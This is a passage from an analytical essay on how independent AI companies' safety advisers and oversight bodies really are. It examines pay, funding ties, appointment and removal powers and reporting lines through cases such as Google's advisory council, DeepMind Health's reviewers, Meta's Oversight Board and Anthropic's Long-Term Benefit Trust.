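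Access is the most obvious thing an unpaid adviser can still lose. She may see models months before anyone else and be able to call a founder whose decisions affect millions of people. Governments and journalists consult her partly because of that access, so if she lost it, she would also lose standing with them. In the cost-of-dissent model, these losses are A and R.

Some advisers will also want a job at an AI company later. Holden Karnofsky's career shows how easily people in this field move between funding, overseeing and working for AI companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later supported Hendrycks's centre, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that he had since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. There is no sign that he went easy on anyone in the hope of a job. But an unpaid adviser who expects to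 spend her career among the same few employers has a financial interest in their good opinion, which a statement about her current pay and shares would not reveal.

A company that collaborates with a researcher can offer her data, computing power and co-authors, none of which appears in her income. If they build a safety test together, she faces a self-review threat, as Hendrycks did. She also gains colleagues at the company whom she likes and would rather not embarrass, much as the Stanford professors had colleagues to consider.

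Shared beliefs are harder to classify, because agreeing with a founder is not a conflict of interest, and the founder may be right. The danger is that a company will choose an adviser who shares its founder's worries, and that neither will look for other risks. When Hendrycks joined xAI, VentureBeat quoted several researchers who thought that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from the harms AI was already causing. An adviser who sincerely disagreed with them could still overlook those harms.

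The belief that dangerous AI is coming anyway, and that a company's own people had better build it first, is especially convenient for the company. An adviser who accepts this will see a delay as helping less careful competitors, and may argue against one without any thought of pleasing the founder. Such agreement doesn't always last. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic counted the AI safety community among its closest allies for most of its five-year history, until some prominent members turned against it in the months before its shares began trading. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to create "a race to the top on safety".

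### Funders with a stake in AI companies

An adviser who takes no money from the company needs another source of income, and in AI safety much of that money comes from people who have invested in AI companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest example. Its founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson's statement cited in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). But the nonprofit, like the OpenAI Foundation, still has a financial interest in the share price.

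Far more money of this kind is coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge Pollard values at $112 billion at the price when trading began, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient Giving will be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth. The technology site TNW concludes that funding for independent scrutiny of AI will come to rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offering price, but within ten days, Nolan reports, it was worth closer to $1 trillion. At that value, the co-founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

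A safety group has more reason to worry about offending a particular donor than about lowering Anthropic's share price. One critical report would rarely move the price, and any loss would be spread over thousands of charities.

Having several donors protects an institute from losing all its funding only if they decide separately. Suppose one institute gets $9 million a year from a single foundation, and a harsh report on an AI company has a 10 per cent chance of ending the grant. Another gets $1 million a year from each of nine foundations, each with the same chance of withdrawing. The expected loss is $900,000 in both cases. But the first institute has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, while the second has a one-in-a-billion chance if the foundations decide separately. If shareholders in the company the report criticises set up all nine, the foundations might well react alike, and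 the second institute would be nearly as exposed as the first.

The MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026 was a chance to see whether such fears keep people quiet. Safety groups that agreed with its attack on Anthropic might have declined to sign to protect their grants or their relationships with the company. There is a little evidence that people do this. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* mentions an employee of a leading AI company who would have signed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence but feared it would harm his career. However, he was on a company's payroll, and his story is second-hand.

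People also decline to sign statements for ordinary reasons. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* answers objections from researchers, most of them outside the leading companies, who agreed that a ban would be desirable but would not sign a statement supporting one. Nobody can tell from a missing signature whether the person was afraid, disliked the wording or thought Anthropic was better than its competitors.

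The signatures that do appear on *The MisAnthropic Statement* are more informative. They include the heads of several safety organisations, among them Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Signing was a smaller financial risk for some than for others. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, so it had little need for money from Anthropic's shareholders. Hendrycks's centre had relied on Open Philanthropy in 2023. Either it had found other money by 2026 or it was willing to take the risk, but its past funding did not stop it from speaking out.

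### Whether a small field can supply independent experts

People who hire safety advisers can reasonably defend many of these ties, because few people understand how to test the most advanced AI systems, and most of them learned by working at the leading companies or with people who did. A company that excluded everyone with a friend, former employer or funder in the industry might have to take advice from someone who didn't understand the tests.

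*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows how closely connected the field is. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a letter saying that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same people connected to several of its members. One had been chief operating officer of METR, which tests AI models, sat on its board, and been a founding adviser to Transluce, another member. The chief executive of Guidelight, which sets safety standards, had worked on policy and ethics at OpenAI and then run the AI programme of a charity that advises donors. Bak-Coleman argues that much of the field grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long treated AI as a leading danger.

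These connections are a reason to check the evaluators' work, but they don't show that any of it was wrong or which way a bias would run. Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight and used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He doesn't seem lenient toward the industry. A reader could suspect him of bias against Anthropic, his former employer's main competitor, but could just as reasonably think that working at OpenAI taught him what to worry about.

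Ties can also make an adviser better informed. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) describe a chief executive who must decide how much to tell his directors. The more he tells them, the better they can advise him, but the more easily they can interfere. He will be more candid with a board he expects to be friendly, so shareholders are sometimes better off with one. This is a mathematical model, not a finding about real boards, but the same thing could easily happen to a safety adviser. Engineers may show an alarming test result to someone they trust but hide it from a stranger.

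The argument does much less to justify calling such an adviser independent. A company that needs an expert it trusts can appoint one, describe her that way, and ask somebody else to check her conclusions. The checker needs enough technical knowledge to follow the evidence, but not necessarily the rare skill of designing the tests, and could come from aviation safety, medicine or computer security. The checker would have ties too, but probably not the same ones.

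Nuclear power has faced the same shortage of experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission always keeps inspectors stationed at power plants, where they inevitably get to know the staff. Bak-Coleman notes that the proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies borrows from this arrangement. The commission pays the inspectors and normally moves them to another site within seven years, so they can learn a plant well without expecting to spend their whole careers among the people who run it.

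## Who appoints the adviser and who can remove them

The operators of a nuclear plant don't choose the government inspectors stationed there and can't dismiss them. Most in-house safety advisers have no such protection, because the company they advise appoints them and can remove them. Pay, equity and personal ties determine how much an adviser would lose along with the role, while the rules on appointment and removal determine how likely she is to lose it (p in the cost-of-dissent model).

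### Four powers over a post

Appointment is the power to choose an adviser. Renewal is the power to decide whether she serves another term. Dismissal is the power to end her role before her term is up, and dissolution is the power to abolish the role or the whole panel. One person may hold all four powers, or a company may divide them.

A company can avoid unwelcome advice through its power to appoint advisers, decline to renew their terms, dismiss them or dissolve the panel, but some of these attract more attention than others. A founder who appoints an adviser who agrees with him may never need to remove her. If he declines to renew a critic's term, he need not give a reason, since it was due to end anyway. Dismissing her mid-term invites questions from reporters. Dissolving the panel removes her along with everyone else, and he can call it a reorganisation. The company can then appoint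 a new panel, as Axon did after most of its ethics board resigned.

Suppose a company promises not to dismiss its adviser during a three-year term but decides alone whether to renew it. She takes a dollar a year in pay, and the role's access and standing are worth $300,000 to her. If she writes an unwelcome report in her first year, the chance that she loses the role over it might be only 5 per cent, because the founder will probably have forgotten it by the time her term ends. If she writes the same report a month before the end, the chance might be 60 per cent. Her expected loss rises from $15,000 to $180,000, although her pay has not changed.

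### How a successful chief executive gets a friendly board

Economists have studied the powers to appoint and remove mainly on company boards. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) treats a board's independence as the result of a bargain between the directors and the chief executive.

1. A chief executive of uncertain ability runs the company for a while, and everyone sees the results.
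2. The directors revise their opinion of him. They either replace him or negotiate with him over his pay and over who will fill empty seats on the board.
3. The new board decides how hard to look for more information about him. More independent boards look harder.
4. If the board finds bad news, it replaces him.

The chief executive already has the job, so further scrutiny can only endanger it, and he wants directors who won't scrutinize him closely. The better his results, the more he gets his way, because a successful chief executive is hard to replace and the directors will give up some independence to keep him.

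Directors also have less to lose by not checking an adviser's value when they already rate him highly. In an invented example, his value to the company, compared with a replacement's, is equally likely to be $10 million above or $10 million below their estimate. If they estimate it at $2 million, there is an even chance that he is worth $8 million less than a replacement, so finding out and replacing him if necessary is worth $4 million on average. If they estimate it at $8 million, the most he can fall short of a replacement is $2 million, and finding out is worth only $1 million on average.

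The model predicts that boards become less independent while a chief executive is doing well and more independent after bad results. This fits Bhagat and Black's finding that companies with low profits made their boards more independent.

The bargain is more troubling when the overseer's job is safety. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, directors protect the company from a poor manager, so they can reasonably monitor less once the manager proves good. A safety adviser protects outsiders, and an AI company that is doing well probably has more powerful models and more users. Success therefore gives its founder more power to insist on a friendly adviser, even as the public has a greater need for one who will challenge the founder.

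### Why directors with doubts keep quiet

Warther (1998), in *Board Effectiveness and Board Dissent*, considers sitting directors who each have some private information about the manager but don't know what the others have learned. If enough of them vote against him, he loses his job, but if the vote fails, he ejects any director who opposed him. A director will therefore vote against him only when her own information is so bad that the others have probably seen something similar.

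A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Let G be what removing a bad manager is worth to her, L what she would lose if he ejected her, and q the chance that enough colleagues will join her. She votes against him if

q × G > (1 − q) × L

which means that q must exceed L/(G + L). If G is $100,000 and L is $300,000, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of her colleagues. If she serves unpaid and L is only $100,000, she still needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. Several directors could all think the manager should go and all vote to keep him, each afraid of being the only rebel.

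Unanimous support for a manager is therefore weak evidence that nobody has doubts. But in Warther's view, such boards can still be useful. A manager who knows that bad enough results would turn the directors against him has a reason to avoid those results, even if nobody ever sees a director vote no.

A lone safety adviser has no vote and no colleagues to join her. For her, q is the chance that someone with power over the founder takes her side, which may be close to zero at a company the founder controls. Members of a panel can at least share what they have learned, if they sometimes meet without anyone from the company present.

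### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) looks for the effects of appointment in data on large American companies between 1996 and 2010. It defines a co-opted director as one who joined after the current chief executive took office. Its main measure is the co-opted share of the board, and a second version gives more weight to directors who have served longer. In the average company, just under half the directors were co-opted.

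A board of ten might have seven independent directors. Six of the ten, including five of the independent directors, might have joined under the current chief executive. The board would be 70 per cent independent by the stock exchanges' definition but also 60 per cent co-opted, and only two of its independent directors would have joined before the chief executive took office.

The more co-opted a board was, the less likely it was to dismiss the chief executive for poor results. Co-opted boards also paid chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to performance, and their companies invested more. The share of directors who were both independent and not co-opted was a better predictor than the usual measure of independence of how well a board monitored the chief executive.

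The measure is crude, since a chief executive may have had little to do with choosing some of the directors who arrived after him. The chief executive's power might also explain these results, as it might explain those in Hwang and Kim's study of social ties. Still, the results suggest that many directors who pass the formal tests feel some loyalty to the chief executive they joined under.

At a company whose founder still runs it, nearly everyone is co-opted in this sense. Hendrycks was co-opted at xAI, and his salary of a dollar a year did not change that.

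### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studied privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing
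- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who worked on AI ethics
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- William Burns, a former American diplomat

Members of Google's AI council were reportedly to serve unpaid. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and a published summary of the discussions. Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, said the council would have no fixed agenda and could not veto projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). He expected its reports to "help keep us honest".

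Critics immediately objected to two members, Gibbens and James. Gibbens seemed an odd choice because Google had written its AI principles after employees rebelled against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. The objections to James were stronger and concerned her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and climate change. Acquisti declined his place within days. Time reported that hundreds of employees had signed a petition to remove James. The number later reached nearly 2,500, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*.

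The petitioners wanted Google to remove one member, James. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google abolished it entirely, explaining that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". Google thereby avoided choosing between angering conservatives by dismissing James and angering its staff by keeping her. But it also removed six other members, or five not counting Gibbens, whom hardly anyone had asked it to remove.

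Google abolished the council after nine days, under pressure over its membership from employees and outsiders who wanted the company to take ethics more seriously. People sometimes cite this as a case of a company silencing its ethicists, but the council had never met or given any advice. We therefore can't tell whether its unpaid members would have been frank. The episode does show that Google could abolish the council whenever it became inconvenient, and that the members had no way to object. Google could have done the same just as easily after a hostile report.

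It also shows that an adviser may have to please people other than managers. An adviser paid a dollar a year could lose the role because staff or journalists dislike her opinions on another subject. That gives her a reason to be careful about what she says in public, even if some would call it accountability.

Much of the trouble came from how Google appointed the members. Several experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted afterwards complained that the company hadn't explained how it chose them. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, criticised Google for not telling the members who their colleagues would be. If Google had published its criteria and consulted the members first, it might have learned of the objections while it could still deal with them privately.

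### DeepMind Health's reviewers

A better test of unpaid oversight had ended a few months earlier at DeepMind, the AI company Google bought in 2014. DeepMind set up a health division that supplied British hospitals with Streams, an app that alerted doctors to patients with kidney injuries. In 2016 it appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers, led by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The reviewers were unpaid, but they had a budget for hiring specialists and published an annual report.

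The reviewers did criticise the company. In their first report, in 2017, they included a security audit that found some minor weaknesses, and complained that DeepMind had been slow to engage with patients and the public. In their second, in June 2018, they asked how the division planned to make money and how it would keep its distance from Alphabet, Google's parent company. They worried that DeepMind might gain too much power over the hospitals that relied on it.

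In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. A spokesperson said the panel had been designed for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. The panel ended soon afterwards.

There is no evidence that DeepMind ended the panel because of what it wrote, and the reorganisation is a plausible reason. But the panel ended just as the question it had recently raised, how independent the division was from Google, became most urgent. Patients who had relied on the panel lost its independent review even though the reviewers had done nothing wrong.

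So people who take no pay can be frank, at least over two years and on subjects of this kind. The reviewers had prominent careers elsewhere and little to fear from DeepMind, but they had no right to continue as reviewers.

### Legal limits on dismissal

The EU's data protection regulation gives one kind of in-house overseer limited protection against dismissal. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they obey it. The officer may be an employee on an ordinary salary. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing" it.

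An employer can usually get around this rule by finding another reason for the dismissal. German law therefore goes further and allows an organisation that must have a data protection officer to dismiss the officer only for just cause, meaning a reason that would justify firing someone without notice. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also headed its legal department, saying it was reorganising and would outsource its legal and data protection work. German courts found that this was not just cause, and Leistritz argued that the German rule went beyond what EU law allowed.

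The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that a country may protect data protection officers more strongly than Article 38(3) of the GDPR does, as long as the protection doesn't defeat the regulation's purpose. Protection would defeat that purpose if it prevented an employer from removing an officer who was no longer qualified or who failed to carry out their duties.

*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a conflict of interest. X-FAB's data protection officer also chaired its works council, which represents employees, and the company removed him as officer at the request of a state regulator. The court applied the same principle and added that a conflict may exist if an officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because he would then be supervising his own decisions. It left the German courts to assess the facts, and the Federal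 Labour Court later decided that the two posts were incompatible.

These rulings distinguish removing an overseer for doing the job from removing one who can't do it properly. A company could write the same distinction into a safety adviser's contract, but the contract would need to specify who decides which kind of case it is, because the company will always have an incentive to call a troublesome adviser incompetent. The officers can at least take such disputes to court. A contract would help the adviser most if it sent them to an outside arbitrator and required the company to give its reasons in writing.

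Job security doesn't make a data protection officer powerful, since the organisation may still ignore the officer's advice. It also doesn't affect who gets appointed, so a company that wants a quiet officer can look for one.

### Meta's Oversight Board and its trust

Meta dealt with both pay and dismissal by placing a trust between itself and the members of its Oversight Board. It put $130 million into the trust in 2019, when it was still called Facebook, and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees use this money to pay the board's members and staff. The members are well paid for part-time work, but Meta can't cut a member's fee over a ruling it dislikes, which is close to the protection Hamilton wanted for judges' salaries.

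Facebook chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other members. The board now takes the lead in selecting new members. Members may serve up to three three-year terms, and the trustees approve renewals. The board's charter lets the trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions about content.

The board has overturned Meta's decisions in most of the cases it has ruled on, but it picks its own cases and tends to pick those where Meta may have made a mistake, which makes the high rate less impressive. It has also made rulings that mattered to the company. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but told Facebook that the suspension could not be open-ended. This forced the company to take responsibility for a decision it would rather have left to the board.

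Most rulings, however, are easy for Meta to follow. Restoring one post doesn't delay a product, and the board's wider policy recommendations aren't binding. Meta didn't need the board's permission to end its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. A safety adviser who recommends delaying a new model is asking for far more, and Meta's tolerance of the board doesn't show that it would tolerate that.

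Meta also has a slower form of removal power, because it can decline to add money to the trust, though it can't take back what it has already put in. The members know roughly how long the money will last, so as a group they face a problem similar to that of the adviser whose term is about to end.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went further by giving its overseers power over the board of directors. Its announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes a body of five "financially disinterested" trustees who hold a special class of stock. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets them elect and remove a number of directors that would grow over time to a majority of the board. The announcement doesn't give the trustees' pay, and a financially disinterested trustee, who can't have a stake in the company, could still receive a fee.

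Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviews. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers. The three lawyers present the short terms as a way for trustees to keep evaluating one another. The terms also mean that a trustee who annoys Anthropic can keep her seat as long as the other trustees support her, but could lose it within a year if she annoys them.

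A body that selects its own members can change character over time. The trust's five original members included Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI alignment. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained from that group. The other members were a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

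The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, had gone to work for Anthropic. He became a trustee in January 2026, when Anthropic emphasised that new trustees have no financial stake in the company. Kahn reports that he left in August to become its first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee. But the rule against a financial stake covers only what trustees own while they serve, so it doesn't prevent Anthropic from hiring them later. Anthropic could close this gap by promising not to hire trustees for two or three years after they leave.

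The trust has also had less power over the board in practice than on paper. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, explains that the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trustees could fill the vacant seat themselves, and they gave up their majority for as long as they left it empty.

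### Who can overrule the trustees

The most disputed provision lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental structure and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The details were hard to check because the trust agreement was not public. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the terms were still undisclosed.

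Four days later Anthropic filed its prospectus for a public share sale. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The filing also describes a new class of stock with a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and on the election of the remaining directors. Another new class gives employees votes on a few matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

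Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed whom the trustees have most reason to fear. Critics had worried that outside investors would override the trust for profit, but ordinary public shareholders now have almost no chance of doing so. The founders may well care more about safety than investors do, but they also run the company, and the trust exists partly to check how they run it. An overseer might side with management against investors who can remove her, but she has more reason to avoid a quarrel with management if the founders and their staff can overrule her.

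Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at the company can say no. For now, the trustees seem to have that power, through the directors they choose, unless the founders persuade the employees to help overrule the trustees. The founders' share will lapse if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees may eventually have more power than they do today.

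The founders also retain some influence over who sits on the board. The trust controls a majority of the seats, so Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require independent directors to handle nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee.

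### Whether protected overseers are bolder

| Overseer | Pay | Who chooses new members | Who can end the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Reportedly none | Google | Google, at any time |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | None | DeepMind | DeepMind, at any time |
| EU data protection officer | Ordinary salary or fee | The organisation | The organisation, but not for doing the job |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Substantial, through a trust | Mainly the board itself | The trustees, but not for decisions on content |
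| Anthropic's trustees | No financial stake | The trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The other trustees, when the one-year term ends |

Token pay does not seem to be the best guide to independence, since the overseers in the first two rows were not clearly bolder than Meta's board. Google's council never had the chance to be bold. DeepMind's reviewers, who were unpaid and easy to remove, criticised the company. Meta's board has also ruled against Meta, though its members were well paid and hard to remove. Both groups seem to have been frank, and they differed most clearly in how long they lasted. DeepMind's panel ended within months of its most searching report, while Meta's board continued for years after its first rulings against the company.

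These cases are far too few to settle the question, and they differ in more than pay and protection. Meta's board, for example, publishes binding decisions, which attract more attention than a panel's annual report. The companies that agree to protect their overseers may be the ones most willing to hear criticism, or they may limit the overseers to subjects that don't threaten the business. Still, Meta's well-paid board has ruled against the company, and DeepMind's reviewers lost their positions even though they served without pay.

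Formal protection against removal has limits too. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within days, although he had no legal power to remove them.

Strong protection can also keep the wrong person in office. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the ice-cream company as a warning. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes the resulting boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawal of nearly $1 billion by American state pension funds. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the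 following months, though a failed takeover bid in early 2022 contributed.

The directors didn't get what they wanted either. Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in 2022 and later spun off its own ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

Fried therefore approves of the provision for overriding Anthropic's trust. Before the listing, he told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will back off if investors are unhappy enough, so they "can't go too far". This is a sensible way to protect investors from a reckless overseer, but the same threat of removal can make a trustee back off when she is right that a model is dangerous.

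Entrenchment can hurt the public as well as investors. A protected adviser might be too complacent, or fall behind a field that changes every few months, and because of her reputation people would still trust her judgment about models she no longer understood. A fixed term limits the damage. If one adviser in five is poor and nobody can remove her, a ten-year term gives the company an average of two years of bad advice per appointment. A three-year term reduces that to about seven months, though it means replacing good advisers more often.

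The court's approach in *Leistritz* seems better than either making an adviser impossible to remove or letting the founder dismiss her at will. A company could appoint its safety adviser for a single term of three or four years and allow early dismissal only for incapacity, misconduct or a real conflict of interest. Someone other than the founder would decide whether a ground applied, and the company would have to publish the reason. If it abolished the post early, she could still publish a final report. The company would give up almost nothing except the ability to dismiss her quietly, and an adviser with enough standing to turn down a salary could ask for these terms before accepting the role.

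## Who the adviser reports to and what they are shown

Job security gives a safety adviser little influence if the person who receives her findings can quietly ignore them. Her reporting line determines who can soften her findings before they reach anyone with the power to act, who has to respond to them, and who finds out if nobody responds.

Suppose an adviser finds that a new model gives far better help with dangerous chemistry than the last one did. She tells the head of the product, who tells the chief executive that testing has raised some chemistry questions and the team is working on them. The chief executive tells the board that testing went well. The product head and the chief executive haven't exactly lied, since each shortened the message for someone busier, but the directors would be alarmed to hear what the adviser originally said.

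Suppose a finding must pass through three people to reach the board, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on without softening it. The board then has a 51 per cent chance of receiving it unsoftened. Making one of the three perfectly reliable would raise that to 64 per cent. Letting the adviser also write to a director, who is just as likely as each of the others to soften the finding, would raise it to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, and the last one assumes that the director decides independently what the board needs to hear. A director who followed the founder's lead would add little.

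### Who could receive the findings

| Recipient | What they can do about a problem | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the product | Fix it, often within days | A delay hurts their own results |
| Chief executive | Overrule any team | Nobody else need hear of it |
| Board committee | Question or overrule the chief executive | It meets occasionally and depends on what managers show it |
| Public body | Investigate or impose penalties | It acts slowly, and only within its legal powers |

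The head of the product is often the right person for the adviser to tell first, because most problems are small and the people who built the model can fix them. This arrangement becomes difficult when a fix would delay the launch.

A founder who controls his company can get almost any problem fixed quickly, which is a good reason for a safety adviser to report to him. But if the adviser reports only to him, the founder can also leave a problem unfixed without anyone else knowing. Goldman described Hendrycks as advising Musk, and Hendrycks was in this position if his findings went only to Musk.

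Internal auditors usually report to the chief executive on everyday administration and to the board on what they find, and the board has a say in their pay and dismissal. A safety adviser could have the same arrangement.

An adviser who turns down a salary may also give up legal protection for reporting dangers to a public body. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers to the authorities. It covers only employees, whereas SB 1047, the vetoed bill that Hendrycks helped draft, would have protected unpaid advisers as well. Lawyers could dispute whether someone paid a dollar a year counts as an employee under SB 53.

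### Access, staff and time

An adviser who reports directly to the board can tell it little if she doesn't know enough to reach a finding. She also needs access to the tests, people to help her interpret them, a budget, and a chance to comment before the company decides. EU law sets separate requirements of this kind for data protection officers, in addition to restricting their dismissal. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to involve the officer in good time, provide resources and access, and let the officer report directly to the highest level of management.

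If a company runs 50 safety tests on a model and two reveal serious problems, an adviser who has time to read ten of the results, picked at random, has a 36 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the two. If the company's staff pick the ten and prefer those that look clean, her chance may be close to zero, however good her judgment is and however little pay she accepts.

In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied how much this matters for company directors. After the Enron scandal, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. The companies that changed their boards were responding to a rule and not to their own poor results, which avoided much of the problem in Bhagat and Black's work. The economists judged how hard each company was for an outsider to understand by how many stock analysts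 followed it, how much the analysts' forecasts disagreed, and how wrong the forecasts were.

Adding outside directors improved performance at companies where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. A study that pooled all the companies would show little effect, which may be partly why Bhagat and Black found none.

A company developing frontier AI is surely among the hardest for outsiders to learn about. Its most important products are secret until launch, and few outsiders could interpret the test results even if they had them. The comparison is loose, since analysts forecast profits and Duchin and colleagues measured benefits to shareholders, not safety. But it suggests that an independent adviser with poor access could make things worse if she replaces a less independent person who knows where to look.

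### Risk officers in banks

Banks offer the best evidence on whether the standing of an internal critic affects the risks a company takes. Their chief risk officers are supposed to stop colleagues from making dangerous but profitable bets, which is close to what a safety adviser does. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of more than seventy large American bank holding companies. The score combined six things:

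- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank
- whether he or she was among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than those of other banks

Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008, and their shares fell less on the worst days.

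A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and also make safer loans, without the officer having much effect on the lending. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by following banks from 1995 to 2010, and found that a higher score in one year went with lower risk in the next. This makes it less likely that low risk produced the high score, but a nervous new chief executive could still have strengthened the risk office and cut risky loans at the same time.

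Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The same doubt about cause applies, but this is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the value of reporting to the board.

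Two of the six items in Ellul and Yerramilli's score measure high pay, which they treated as a sign of authority. An adviser on a dollar a year would score zero on both. This complicates the case for token pay, because the large salary that signals authority also raises the cost of dissent. The earlier model allows for both effects. The unpaid adviser whom the company usually ignores keeps quiet, because speaking is worth only $10,000 to her and has an expected cost of $60,000. For a risk officer with a $300,000 salary and no shares, the expected cost is $120,000. But if she also values preventing a bad release at $1 million, and her rank gives her a one-in-five chance of doing so, speaking is worth $200,000 to her, and she speaks.

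Paying an adviser more would not by itself make traders or engineers listen to her. Banks probably pay well for people they already intend to listen to, and a famous scientist may have authority without a salary. Still, employees who know that the head of sales earns millions and the safety adviser earns a dollar may conclude that the adviser's objections count for less.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

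OpenAI has done more than most AI companies to bring safety matters before its board. In May 2024, it set up a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's four members, so he was helping to review his own decisions. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that he left the committee in September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Kolter had co-founded Gray Swan, the auditing company in which Hendrycks had his disputed stake.

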